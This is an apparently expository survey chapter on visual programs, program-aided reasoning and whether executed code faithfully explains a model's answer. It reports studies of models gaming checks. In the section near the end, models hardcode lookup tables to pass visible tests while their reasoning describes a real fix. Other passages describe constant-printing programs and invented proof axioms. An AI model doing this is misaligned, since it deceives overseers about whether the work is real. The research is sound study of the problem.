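| Flexible "count" module that sees image features | 71.2% | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| "Count" only adds up the boxes' probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 | 0.31 |
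| "Count" also allows for overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| As above, with "find" and "filter" trained first on labelled boxes | 69.6% | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| As above, and modules see only their own words | 68.7% | 0.47 | 0.52 |

The version in the first row answered almost as well as an ordinary network without modules, which scored 71.7%, but its "find" module rarely found the right objects. In one example, "find" gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, and "count" still returned the correct number, three. The "count" module could do the finding itself because it had access to the image features, and training rewarded only the final answer.

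The other rows show the remedies. A simpler "count" module cannot do the work of "find", so training has to improve "find" to get the count right. Training on labelled boxes directly trains "find" and "filter" to do what their names say. The last remedy stops information from leaking between words. In one picture, find[llamas] selected none of the llamas when the whole sentence was available, presumably because it was searching for llamas that were eating. It selected them once the other words were hidden.

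Together these changes more than quadrupled the score but lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, and "find" still scored only 0.52. Scores also varied by object, averaging 0.71 for programs that looked for dogs and 0.05 for those that looked for safety pins.

Subramanian and colleagues ran a similar test on questions about written passages. Training the modules on their intended outputs cut the error in those outputs from 11.2 to 6.5 and slightly improved the answers. It also raised the score on question types not seen in training from 32.3 to 78.3. On questions about photographs, however, networks whose modules behaved as named did not generalize better, and the network whose modules matched their names least tended to do best. Developers who care only about accuracy therefore have no consistent reason to make modules do what their names say.

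### Programs that call ready-made vision models

Another approach builds programs from modules that already work on their own. *Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) describes VisProg, in which the language model GPT-3 is given about twenty examples of instructions with matching programs, then writes a program for a new instruction without access to the image. The program can call any of 20 modules, some of which are existing vision models and others ordinary code for jobs such as cropping and counting. To answer "Is the vehicle in the top of the image?", the program crops the image to its top part, searches there for vehicles, counts the boxes found, and returns "yes" if there are any.

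ViperGPT, which Surís, Menon and Vondrick (2023) presented in *ViperGPT*, lets the code-writing model Codex use all of Python. Codex receives a description of the available functions, but not the code behind them. One of the questions is how many muffins each child in a photograph can have for it to be fair. Codex wrote this program:

| Line of the program | What does the work | Result |
|---|---|---|
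| `image_patch = ImagePatch(image)` | Python | The image, ready for searching |
| `muffin_patches = image_patch.find("muffin")` | GLIP, a learned object detector | 8 regions |
| `kid_patches = image_patch.find("kid")` | GLIP | 2 regions |
| `return str(len(muffin_patches) // len(kid_patches))` | Python | 4 |

The double slash means division that drops any remainder. If GLIP missed one muffin, Python would divide 7 by 2 and return 3 without an error. If GLIP missed both children, Python would stop, because it cannot divide by zero. In both cases the program translates the question well, and the fault is in a learned component it calls.

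VisProg and ViperGPT needed no training for the tasks, and they beat some of the models they were built on. VisProg scored 50.5% on a sample of GQA, a set of questions that take several steps to answer, compared with 47.8% for the question-answering model it calls. On statements about pairs of photographs, it scored 62.4%, below the 76.3% of a model trained for that task. ViperGPT scored 48.1% on GQA, compared with 44.7% for BLIP-2, one of its modules. On OK-VQA, whose questions require outside knowledge, ViperGPT scored 51.9% and BLIP-2 scored 45.9%.

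The intermediate results also helped people correct the system. VisProg produces an illustrated record of each step's input and output. After inspecting about 100 records per task, Gupta and Kembhavi could attribute errors to particular steps. In GQA, for example, the program itself was wrong in 16% of cases. They also used the records to reword instructions, for instance by asking for a "kitchen appliance" instead of an "item". On a task of labelling people and objects in pictures, rewording the instructions raised the F1 score from 63.7% to 75.7%.

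Surís and colleagues write that their approach "guarantees faithfulness by construction." A survey, *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), similarly treats the program as the explanation of the reasoning. The claim is partly right, because GLIP, the detector behind `find`, learned to detect objects before ViperGPT existed, so no later training could turn `find` into something else, and Python does compute the 4 from the 8 and the 2.

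Another of ViperGPT's programs has to pick out a drink with zero alcohol. It finds each drink, uses BLIP-2 to identify it, and then asks GPT-3 whether it contains alcohol. A reader can see that GPT-3 returned "no" for one of them, but not how it produced that answer. A readable program shows which learned modules it calls, but not what they compute internally. A reader can check the returned value independently, which is easy for eight boxes around muffins but harder for a fact about a drink.

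### How much the programs contributed

ViperGPT's advantage over BLIP-2 might come from breaking questions into steps, or from something else in the system. In *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition*, Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun (2023) noticed that ViperGPT's developers had chosen a different set of modules for each benchmark. When Khandelwal and colleagues gave ViperGPT the full set on every benchmark, its average score on GQA and OK-VQA went from 8.7 percentage points above BLIP-2's to 0.8 points below.

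The 8.7 points may overstate the original advantage, because BLIP-2 scored lower when Khandelwal and colleagues ran it than in the results Surís and colleagues cited. With the cited scores, the advantage was 4.7 points. Khandelwal and colleagues also lacked the original task-specific prompts, so they could not reproduce the system exactly. Still, the programs gave no average benefit on these two benchmarks when people did not select the modules.

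Khandelwal and colleagues then removed modules. Without BLIP-2, the system kept 84% of its performance on questions with free-form answers, so the other modules could often make up for the loss. With BLIP-2 as the only module, it kept 95%, and on multiple-choice questions it did better than with the full set. They observed that in this version the program often just passed the question to BLIP-2 in a single step. Such a program is readable, but it doesn't show how the system reached the answer.

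In another experiment, a language model broke questions down without code, asking BLIP-2 one follow-up question at a time, in English, until it was ready to answer. On three sets of free-form questions, this method performed 92% as well as the BLIP-2-only version of ViperGPT. On multiple-choice science questions, it scored 64.6%, against 47.7% for that version. Much of the benefit of taking steps therefore doesn't depend on writing them in Python, although English steps lose Python's exact counting and sorting.

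### Visual programming in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still develop visual programs and now often train their parts. *No Labels, No Problem* (2025) presents VALOR, which trains both a program-writing model with eight billion weights and the vision side of the system, using other models to check their output. VALOR scored 63.0% on a subset of GQA, against 46.9% for VisProg and 42.0% for ViperGPT. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) trains the vision models inside VisProg's programs, starting with programs that make one vision-model call and working up to four. If such training rewards only final answers, it could recreate the problem that Subramanian and colleagues found, in which modules stop doing what their names say.

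Visual programs still depend on perception when a better model writes them. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) ran ViperGPT with programs written by GPT-4o. ViperGPT roughly matched end-to-end models on two logic tasks, where its detector located all the digits or shapes, but did much worse at adding digits shown in images. When a weaker model wrote the programs, accuracy on the addition task fell almost to zero.

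Visual programs also compete with multimodal models, which take in images directly. *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues* (2026) notes that several of the best earlier results on BLINK, a test of visual perception, came from methods without tools. Other multimodal models write code to crop, enlarge or rotate the image before they answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond NL2Code*, separate this arrangement from the older one. With *I* for the image and the other letters as before, the two are:

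*y* = E(*a*, *I*)

*y* = M(*q*, E(*a*, *I*))

In one kind of system, which includes VisProg and ViperGPT, the answer is whatever the program returns. In a second kind, the program returns a new image and the model writes the answer. The model usually still has the original image, so it can answer without using the new one.

Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeV*, tested how often the crops made by two image-cropping models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, were relevant. They gave the models questions about small objects in large photographs, and GPT-4o judged whether any of the crops contained the object in question. At least one crop did in 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's. In the rest, the models had cropped the wrong place and answered correctly anyway, perhaps by guessing from the answer options.

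A crop that contains the object does not prove that the model used it. *FaithEyes* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) cites one experiment in which corrupting the intermediate images barely changed models' answers, and another in which models did nearly as well without those images.

Both groups blame training that rewards correct answers or tool use regardless of what the tool returns. So Hou and colleagues added a reward for crops that contain useful evidence, and report many more relevant crops with no loss of accuracy. Wang and colleagues have the model itself judge each new image while it works. If it judges an image unhelpful, the system discards the image and returns only the verdict and its reasons, so that the model can try another crop. Wang and colleagues also report more relevant images at similar accuracy. However, the judge is the same learned model with a different prompt, and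 it can misread a crop just as it can when answering.

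## Programs as steps in a model's reasoning

VisProg and ViperGPT relied on learned vision models for much of their work. When a question consists only of words and numbers, Python can do all the remaining work once the model has written its program. Gao and colleagues developed PAL ("program-aided language models") for these questions, as an alternative to *chain of thought*, in which a model reasons in ordinary language before answering.

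### What goes into the prompt

Both methods use few-shot prompting, which means putting a few solved problems in front of the new one. This doesn't change the model's weights. With *t* for a passage of written reasoning and the other letters as before, the two kinds of prompt look like this:

Chain of thought: *q*₁ *t*₁ *y*₁, *q*₂ *t*₂ *y*₂, …, *q*

PAL: *q*₁ *a*₁, *q*₂ *a*₂, …, *q*

A chain-of-thought prompt gets the model to write its reasoning and then an answer, while a PAL prompt gets it to write only a program, because the examples in the prompt contain no answers. When Gao and colleagues added answers to the examples, the model they used, Codex, wrote a program and then worked out the result itself. It solved 23.2% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions, compared with 72.0% when Python ran the programs and 19.7% when Codex answered with no intermediate steps.

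Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, published a very similar method shortly after PAL. They argue that it helps with repeated calculations. If a model gets each addition right 90% of the time, its chance of getting 50 in a row right is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent. A program can express the 50 additions as a loop of a few lines. In another of their examples, finding an interest rate requires solving a cubic equation. The program names the unknown rate, builds the equation in steps and passes it to SymPy, a Python library that does algebra.

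Chen and colleagues also tried a prompt with no examples, only an instruction to write a program. The model sometimes wrote its reasoning in comments, which Python ignores, instead of in code. Comments begin with #, so the researchers made the model less likely to produce that symbol. With this change, Codex solved 57.0% of the problems in GSM8K. The 40.5% they cite for chain of thought without examples came from GPT-3, so some of the difference may be due to the model.

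### What the interpreter contributed in 2022

About half the numbers in GSM8K are whole numbers from 0 to 8, which makes the arithmetic easy. Gao and colleagues therefore made a second version, GSM-Hard, by replacing one number in each question with a random number of up to seven digits. Codex solved these shares of the two sets:

| Method | GSM8K | GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 19.7% | 5.0% |
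| Chain of thought | 65.6% | 23.1% |
| PAL | 72.0% | 61.2% |

To test whether large numbers confused the model's reasoning as well as its arithmetic, Gao and colleagues compared what it wrote for the easy and hard versions of 25 questions. In 16 cases the reasoning was nearly identical, so the main problem was the arithmetic. One question was about the price of a bag after a 5% discount. When the bag was marked at $140, the model took 95% of the price and correctly answered $133. When it was marked at $3,921,772.07, the model set up the same calculation but answered $3,730,654.07, about $5,000 too much.

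PAL's score also fell, by about 11 points. Python handles seven-digit numbers as reliably as small ones, so the drop came from errors in the programs or the answer key. Gao and colleagues had used PAL to produce most of the key. When a program answered an original question correctly, they inserted the larger number and ran it again to get the new answer. A program can give the right answer through faulty reasoning, and the key would then contain an error that favours PAL. They checked 25 of the programs by hand and found them all correct, so such errors probably explain little of PAL's 38-point lead.

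Some of the altered questions make no sense. One describes a bumper-car rink with 75 cars, of which 9,318,738 are red, and asks how many are yellow. A program that follows the question's wording returns −46,593,607, and Python reports no error.

In another test, Gao and colleagues replaced the descriptive variable names in their example programs with single letters, and accuracy on arithmetic problems fell from 71.8% to 59.0%, below the 63.1% for chain of thought. Adding comments explaining each letter raised it to 69.0%, so the names must have helped the model translate the questions into code. Putting each example program on a single line lowered the score on GSM8K to 47.8%. The model evidently needed to write out the steps, even though Python did the calculating.

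Correcting the arithmetic in ordinary written reasoning helped much less than using programs. When Chen and colleagues used a calculator to fix the equations in Codex's chains of thought, the model's score on GSM8K rose from 63.1% to 65.4%, while Program of Thoughts reached 71.6%. They attribute the small gain to the rigidity of the correction step. Programs helped more on FinQA, a set of questions about company finances that often involve numbers in the millions, where Codex's score rose from 40.4% with chain of thought to 64.5% with programs.

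Programs helped only models that could write them well. The early model text-davinci-001 solved 26.5% of problems with chain of thought but only 8.6% with PAL. Programs raised the score of GPT-4, a much stronger model, from 92.0% to 97.2% on GSM8K and by more on FinQA, from 58.2% to 74.0%.

### Who decides what counts as a vegetable

One of the examples in PAL's prompts asks how many vegetables somebody has. The person owns two onions, two potatoes, a cabbage, a cauliflower and a lettuce, along with three fridges, two tables and a chair. With its entries reordered and its names shortened, the program is:

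```
vegetables = {
    'onion': 2,
    'potato': 2,
    'cabbage': 1,
    'cauliflower': 1,
    'lettuce': 1
}
answer = sum(vegetables.values())
```

The part in curly brackets is a dictionary, Python's name for a set of labelled values. Python adds the five values and returns 7. The person who wrote this worked example had already left out the chair, the tables and the fridges. When the model writes a similar program for a new question, it selects which items to include.

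The addition is *delegated computation*, which the program passes to the executor. Choosing what to count is *undelegated judgement*, because the model does this itself while writing the program. Python would return 5 if the model left out the onions and 10 if it included the fridges, and in both cases the program would run without an error.

A reader can check the model's choice by comparing the dictionary with the question, which is easy for eight household items. But the program contains no rule for what makes something a vegetable, so it doesn't show whether the model would count a tomato next time. An engineer could instead have the program look up each object in a fixed list of vegetables. The decision would then be the same every time and could be inspected in advance, but the program would miss any vegetable the engineer forgot to list.

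Codex solved 96.7% of such counting questions with PAL and 73.0% with chain of thought. It was evidently good at sorting everyday objects but much worse at counting them. Because the interpreter does the addition in PAL, the remaining errors must come from the programs the model wrote.

Some questions depend on rules that engineers have already written into software. In one, Jane was born on the last day of February 2001 and turns 16 today, and the model has to give the date 24 hours later. Using chain of thought, the model stated that February has 28 days and then answered February 29, 2017, a date that does not exist. The PAL program added 16 years and 24 hours to her date of birth using Python's calendar functions, which give March 1. The model still had to understand the question, but Python applied the leap-year rules.

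In *Code as Agent Harness*, a survey of systems built around code, Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) call methods like PAL "program-delegated reasoning". They add that a person's intent and the model's internal reasoning are "not themselves code". Gao and colleagues point out that any solver or compiler could take Python's place. Later sections cover logic solvers and the claim that an executed program explains its answer.

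### Chain of Code

Some judgements are hard to write as code. To count the sarcastic remarks in an essay, a program needs a function that recognizes sarcasm, and nobody knows how to write one that handles every case. *Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2023) lets the model write the program as if such a function existed. Python runs the program line by line. When it cannot run a line, the system gives the model the question, the program so far and the history of the variables' values, and the model writes what the values should be after that line. Python then continues from there.

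Li and colleagues use a question much like the vegetable one. Somebody has an orange, a violin, two peaches, an apple, a pepper and three plums, and wants to know how many fruits that makes. The program goes through the objects in turn:

| Step | What carries it out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| List the objects and their quantities | Python | Six kinds of object |
| Set `num_fruits` to 0 | Python | 0 |
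| `is_fruit(object)`, once for each object | The model | True for the orange, peaches, apple and plums |
| Add the quantity if the object is a fruit | Python | 1 + 2 + 1 + 3 |
| `answer = num_fruits` | Python | 7 |

The total shows that the model did not count the pepper, which is botanically a fruit but usually treated as a vegetable in cooking. In PAL's version of such a problem, the model would have left the pepper out of the dictionary without comment. Here the decision is a separate step with a recorded result, so a reader can find and change it.

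In symbols, let *s*ᵢ be the values of all the variables after line *i*, which is written *ℓ*ᵢ. Then

*s*ᵢ = E(*ℓ*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ₋₁) if Python can run the line

*s*ᵢ = M(*q*, *ℓ*₁, …, *ℓ*ᵢ, *s*₀, …, *s*ᵢ₋₁) if it cannot

PAL guarantees that a correct program gives a correct answer. Chain of Code keeps this guarantee only if Python runs every line. Otherwise, the answer also depends on the values the model supplies, which may differ between runs. The name `is_fruit` describes what the step should do, as `find` did in the module networks, but doesn't ensure that the step does it. The model also has the whole question available while it simulates a line, so other parts of the question could affect whether it classifies the pepper as a fruit.

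Chain of Code can also hide ordinary bugs. In PAL, a program that tries to divide by zero stops with an error, so people know that something is wrong. Although Chain of Code was built to handle lines that no interpreter could run, it sends any line that causes an error to the model. The model may then write down a plausible value and let the program continue.

Li and colleagues tested the method on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 kinds of task chosen because language models found them difficult. With the model text-davinci-003, they got these average scores:

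| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Chain of Code | 84% |
| Chain of thought | 72% |
| The model simulates every line and records the variables | 63% |
| The model simulates the program and gives only the answer | 57% |
| Python runs the whole program or the attempt fails | 48% |

People averaged 68%. The version that used only Python failed at almost all the tasks that were mainly about language, because Python could not run the programs written for them. On those tasks Chain of Code did about as well as chain of thought, so its advantage came from tasks with something to compute. The score was close to 100% when Python could run all the code and the same program worked for every question of a type.

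### Interpreters inside reasoning models

PAL ran each program once, at the end, and returned whatever Python printed. Program of Thoughts usually did the same, but for some multiple-choice questions it gave the program's output back to the model. In one question, the program calculates that two trains will meet 2.05 hours after 11 a.m., but the answer options are clock times. The model had to convert the result to 1:03 p.m. and pick an option.

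Reasoning models, which write at length before they answer, have made this exchange routine. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (2026) describes the progression from PAL and Program of Thoughts to models that learn to use an interpreter through reinforcement learning, with rewards for answers that a program can check. In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) released o3 and o4-mini, which it had trained through reinforcement learning to decide when and how to use tools, including Python. With Python, o4-mini solved 99.5% of the problems in AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. OpenAI warned against comparing this score with those of models without tools, because a computer makes the competition easier.

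The interpreter's output becomes part of the text that these models continue from. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this with a model finding the eigenvalues of a small matrix, two numbers that describe how the matrix stretches space. Partway through its reasoning, the model calls Python, which returns 1.38196601 and 3.61803399. The model rounds them and gives the correct exact form, (5 ± √5)/2. It then writes that these are the golden ratio and its conjugate. Nothing checked that claim, and it is wrong, since the golden ratio is about 1.618.

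Models have also become better at calculating without help. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models can multiply three-digit numbers with over 90% accuracy without writing any reasoning, although five-digit numbers were still too hard for the leading models in July 2026. Written reasoning extends their range, but *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that models needed between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens, or word fragments, for a single calculation. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) notes that commercial models often use tools for larger sums, but it tested small models without tools. One with two billion weights got 56.4% of multiplications right, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average, which makes them hard to spot.

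Two experiments from 2026 repeat the old comparison between running code and having a model simulate it. In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave six models 40 kinds of task, such as arithmetic, sorting and finding routes through networks. The models solved 17.2% by reasoning in ordinary language, 17.4% by writing code and simulating it, and 48.8% when Python ran the same code. The six were smaller or older models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the gap may well be narrower for the best ones. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), researchers took the interpreter away from two models that had just used it successfully. The models could still see the working program, but they solved at most 0.4% of the problems.

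The best evidence for stronger models comes from longer tasks. *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading models on 323 tasks in simulated versions of a game, a music service and a meeting planner. A typical task is to add all the unavailable songs among a user's favourites to a playlist, and an attempt counts only if the final database is exactly right. The models first called the product's functions one at a time. In a second test, they could also write Python programs that called the same functions in loops. All 11 models improved, with Claude Opus 4.8 rising from 68.8% to 81.1% and Gemini 3.5 Flash from 42.6% to 62.5%. The average number of separate tool calls per task fell from 60 to 16.

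Code helped most with tasks that required filtering records by several conditions, with an average gain of 10.6 points, and least with exact decisions about thresholds, rankings or capacity, with a gain of 7.6 points. Zheng and colleagues conclude that code mainly takes over computation and leaves the reasoning to the model. The three-point difference is weak support for this, because many tasks belong to several categories and a program can check whether a room is large enough as easily as it can filter a list.

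Even with code, no model succeeded on all three attempts for more than 69% of the tasks. Every attempt began with an identical copy of the database, so when a model succeeded on one attempt at a task and failed on another, the difference came from what it wrote.

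## Executed programs as explanations of an answer

Developers can present an executed program as the explanation of the answer it produced. Surís and colleagues did so when they called ViperGPT's programs faithful by construction. Their argument is valid, but it covers only what happens after the model has finished writing the program.

### Faithful, plausible and correct explanations

An explanation is *faithful* if it reports what produced the answer. It is *plausible* if people find it convincing, and *correct* if its statements are true and its steps support the right answer. An explanation can have any one of these properties without the other two, as the question about Olivia's bagels shows. She has 23 dollars, buys five bagels at 3 dollars each, and has 8 dollars left.

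| Property that holds | Case |
|---|---|
| Faithful only | Python runs a program that subtracts 3 from 23 and returns 20. The program did produce the 20, but it is wrong, and anyone who compares it with the question will notice that it ignores the number of bagels. |
| Plausible only | A user mentions that a friend got 20, and the model copies this. It then writes that the bagels cost 3 dollars, which leaves 20. The sentence reads smoothly, but the cost is wrong and the friend's guess was the real source. |
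| Correct only | The model remembers the 8 from its training data and attaches a valid proof in several pages of logical notation. Few readers can follow the proof, and the model did not use it. |

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against confusing faithfulness with plausibility. In one of their examples, a separate component learns from human-written explanations how to explain a system's decisions. It is trained to produce text like the text people write, whether or not that text reflects how the system reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since people may rely on it in matters with legal consequences.

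### The argument from execution

A model's answer need not follow from its chain of thought. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) gives several examples. In one, the model answers 0 to an arithmetic problem, although 0 appears nowhere in its reasoning. In another, it correctly reasons that a hummingbird weighs much more than a pea, then gives the opposite of the answer this implies. Correcting the reasoning and asking again may not help, because the model can ignore the corrected version too.

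Running a program closes this gap. The argument goes as follows:

1. The answer is whatever the executor returns when it runs the artifact, so *y* = E(*a*).
2. The executor is deterministic, which means that the same artifact always gives the same result, and it follows rules that people can look up.
3. Therefore anyone who has the artifact and the rules can retrace every step from *a* to *y*, and the artifact shows how the answer was produced.

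The argument depends on the readable rules as well as on determinism. Engineers can make a language model deterministic by having it always pick the most likely next word, but nobody could retrace its steps.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, break faithfulness into three conditions, which they wrote for chains of thought. With *a* for the explanation, the first two are

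*H*(*y* | *a*) ≈ 0

*I*(*q*; *y* | *a*) ≈ 0

Here *H* is the uncertainty about the answer that remains once someone has the explanation, and *I* is how much the request would still add to that person's knowledge of the answer. The third, causal condition is that changing the explanation must change the answer. Chains of thought often fail at least one of these conditions. An executed program that uses no outside data meets all three, because the program alone determines the result.

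### Faithful Chain-of-Thought

Lyu and colleagues built their method on this argument. In the translation stage, a model writes a mixture of English comments and code. It uses the comments to split the question into smaller ones, note which depend on others, and quote the supporting facts. In the problem-solving stage, a designed component runs the code. PAL, which appeared at about the same time, used only Python, while Lyu and colleagues also used a planner and engines for logical rules.

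In one question, Gabrielle drives her daughter Dorothy to the hospital, and Dorothy's son Vincent arrives later. The model has to work out how Vincent is related to Gabrielle. It writes that Vincent is Dorothy's son and that Dorothy is Gabrielle's daughter. A small inference engine then applies the rule that a daughter's son is a grandson and returns "grandson". A reader can check the two facts against the story and look up the rule.

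Lyu and colleagues tested the method with Codex on ten datasets, and it beat chain of thought on nine. These are five of them:

| Dataset | What runs the code | Chain of thought | Faithful Chain-of-Thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | Python | 63.3% | 72.3% |
| Date Understanding | Python | 59.9% | 81.6% |
| CLUTRR (family relations) | Relation rules | 48.5% | 58.9% |
| SayCan (plans for a kitchen robot) | Planner | 86.4% | 89.3% |
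| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions needing general knowledge) | Datalog interpreter | 72.5% | 63.0% |

StrategyQA contains questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. They are hard mostly because they require recalling facts, which an interpreter cannot do. The model also had to write Datalog, a language of facts and rules that was probably rare in its training data. Lyu and colleagues examined questions that only chain of thought got right and found that 29% of the errors were in Datalog syntax.

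Like Gao and colleagues, they had Codex state the answer itself after writing the program. Its score fell by 50.8 points on GSM8K, to 21.5%, and by roughly 20 points on dates and family relations. Codex evidently could not have worked out most of the arithmetic answers in advance, so Python's steps produced them. The score on the robot tasks did not fall. Each action in those plans corresponds directly to something in the model's translation, which leaves the planner little to do.

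Lyu and colleagues also asked people with programming experience to judge 100 programs from each kind of task, using only programs that had led to right answers. The judges found 92% of the arithmetic programs fully correct, 88% of those about family relations, and 66.7% of those for StrategyQA. After examining the rejected family-relation programs, the researchers attributed all the rejections to ambiguities in the dataset, such as whether a child's grandmother is someone's mother or mother-in-law. They describe this as a test of plausibility, but the judges had to say whether the reasoning was correct.

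Lyu and colleagues limit their claim to the second stage. They write that the translation stage is "still opaque", because nothing shows how the model got from the question to the code. This limit matters more when the model does more of the work before the executor starts.

### A program that prints a constant

Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025), in *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, print a program that OpenAI's o3-mini wrote to plan a trip. A traveller has 16 days and wants to spend seven in Bucharest, seven in Lyon and four in Porto, with a wedding in Bucharest during the first week. Direct flights connect only Bucharest with Lyon and Lyon with Porto, and a day with a flight counts for both cities. In shortened form, the program is:

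```
def compute_itinerary():
    total_days = 16
    days_in_lyon = 7
    # Lyon lasts from day 7 to day f2
    # f2 - 7 + 1 = 7, so f2 = 13
    return [("1-7", "Bucharest"),
            ("7-13", "Lyon"),
            ("13-16", "Porto")]
```

The plan is right, and both premises of the argument hold, since Python ran the program and would return the same list every time. But the reasoning is in the comments, which Python skips, so the plan stays the same if a reader changes `days_in_lyon` to 5. The program meets all three of Jia and colleagues' conditions: it determines the output, the request adds nothing, and editing the list changes the result. But it no longer explains why the traveller should follow this plan rather than another, because the model chose the plan before Python ran the program.

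Amonkar and colleagues conclude that such programs cancel the advantage in interpretability. A reader can still check the plan against the request, but could do the same with a plan in plain English. The function's name adds to the problem, because a human programmer would normally make a function called `compute_itinerary` compute an itinerary. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes this kind of mismatch in a study of highlighted text, where a faithful explanation can still mislead people because they read human behaviour into it.

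Programs that rely on the model's own solving are rare but hard to detect from their results. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) had three reasoning models write 2,000 programs for scheduling problems, logic puzzles and block stacking, and told them to leave the solving to the program. In 85% of cases the models still did some of the solving in their written reasoning, and they usually reached a complete answer. Of the 1,791 programs that ran, 47 printed an answer from the reasoning, and 40 of these came from one model on one task. Another 88 had some of the model's decisions written into them, such as the order in which to meet friends. A further 28 searched for a solution in an order that led them to the answer the model already had.

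Among programs that only printed a constant, all 26 passed the output test when the answer in the reasoning was right, and all 19 failed when it was wrong. When the reasoning was right, the test therefore could not distinguish these programs from ones that computed the answer. Programs that solved the problem again from scratch gave the right answer in 32% of the 84 cases where the reasoning had given a wrong one.

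Warning the models against solving in advance almost eliminated the constants, but some programs still followed an order the model had chosen in its reasoning. Hiding the values worked better. In two scheduling tasks, the researchers replaced every name, time and duration with a placeholder and gave the program the real values only when it ran, so the model could not write a actual meeting time into the code. The amount of solving in the reasoning fell by 97%, with no loss of accuracy. The method requires problems whose values can be separated cleanly from their structure, as they can in a calendar, and many other requests don't meet that requirement.

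### Facts from the model's memory

In one example, Lyu and colleagues ask a model whether a pear would sink in water. The model writes down a density for each, and Datalog compares them. The premises are true in this case, but the program shows only that the answer follows from the two numbers, not where the numbers came from or whether they are true.

In another case, the model had to say whether Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success. Its program gave the expected answer, "true", but relied on the statement that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India. This explanation is faithful but incorrect. Such accidents are common with yes-or-no questions, because a false fact still has a good chance of leading to the right answer. A reader could find the false statement in the program, which would not have been possible from the answer alone.

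A model can also add assumptions that the request does not contain. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim (2026) gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 303 logic problems to translate and prove in Lean. When the models did both jobs together, Kim found no systematic cheating, and they tended to report failure instead of forcing a proof. Kim then had the models translate the premises first and write the proof in a separate step. GPT-5 sometimes invented extra axioms while proving, which Kim could detect because they were missing from the translation. DeepSeek-R1 mistranslated premises in the first step, and comparing the steps did not expose this because the proof used the same wrong premises. Lean could not detect either fault because it checks only whether the conclusion follows from the premises it is given.

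### Comments that do not match the code

Lyu and colleagues include English comments partly so that people who cannot program can follow the reasoning and correct it. However, the answer depends only on the code, and their main experiments do nothing to make the comments match it. A model could write:

```
# Five bagels at 3 dollars each
money_spent = bagel_cost
```

Python ignores the first line and sets the spending to 3 dollars. The argument from execution still applies to the second line, but the comment is an ordinary explanation by a language model and may not be faithful. A person who reads only the comments no longer learns how the system got its answer.

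Lyu and colleagues tried rules that link the code to its comments. If a comment lists the earlier results that a step depends on, the code must use those results and no others. Between 1.0% and 8.9% of the programs broke at least one of the rules. Enforcing all of them lowered accuracy on every arithmetic dataset, by up to 5.9 points. Such rules could catch the missing number of bagels, but not a minus sign where the comment calls for addition.

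The comments affected what the model wrote, since removing them from the prompt cut accuracy on family relations from 58.9% to 9.3%. They may therefore belong in a full account of how the model produced the code, even though the executor never uses them.

In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) trained small models to write an explanation of some code followed by a short claim that software could check. During the explanation, a simple classifier could recover the correct claim from the model's internal state 98.6% of the time, but the explanations, though fluent, described unrelated algorithms. The models were far smaller than current ones, so the experiment shows that such an extreme mismatch between internal state and explanation can happen, but not how often it does.

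### Lookup tables that pass the tests

Sometimes the requested product is the program itself, and tests determine whether it works. Suppose that a function should square any number and that the visible tests try 2, 3 and 10. This version passes all of them:

```
def square(n):
    return {2: 4, 3: 9, 10: 100}[n]
```

Jia and colleagues trained versions of Google's Gemma 3 to repair faulty programs and rewarded them for passing visible tests. The models soon passed nearly 100% of the visible tests, but their pass rate on hidden tests levelled off at about 32%. Lookup tables became more common in their code as training went on. With ordinary training, the model's written reasoning almost never mentioned the table and instead described a genuine analysis of the bug.

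Both premises also hold here. Python returns 9 for the input 3 because the table contains that pair, and the program explains this result completely. The program contains no method for squaring, so it does not explain how to get the answer for 4, and Python stops with an error on that input. The code is still a better guide than the model's reasoning because anyone who opens it can see the table. Someone who looks only at the test results and the reasoning would think the bug was fixed.

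The researchers also changed the training so that only the reasoning text contributed directly to the weight updates. The models kept writing lookup tables, but they stated the plan in their reasoning much more often, which would let a monitor catch it.

### When the model simulates the run

In the cases so far, an executor really did run the program. Arakelyan, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *FLARE*, give up this premise deliberately. Like Chain of Code, FLARE is meant for questions that are hard to write as strict programs, such as whether all parts of an aloe vera plant taste good. The model writes a plan, then a program in the logic language Prolog, then a simulation of what Prolog would do, and finally the answer. With *p* for the plan and *s* for the simulation,

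*y* = M(*q*, *p*, *a*, *s*)

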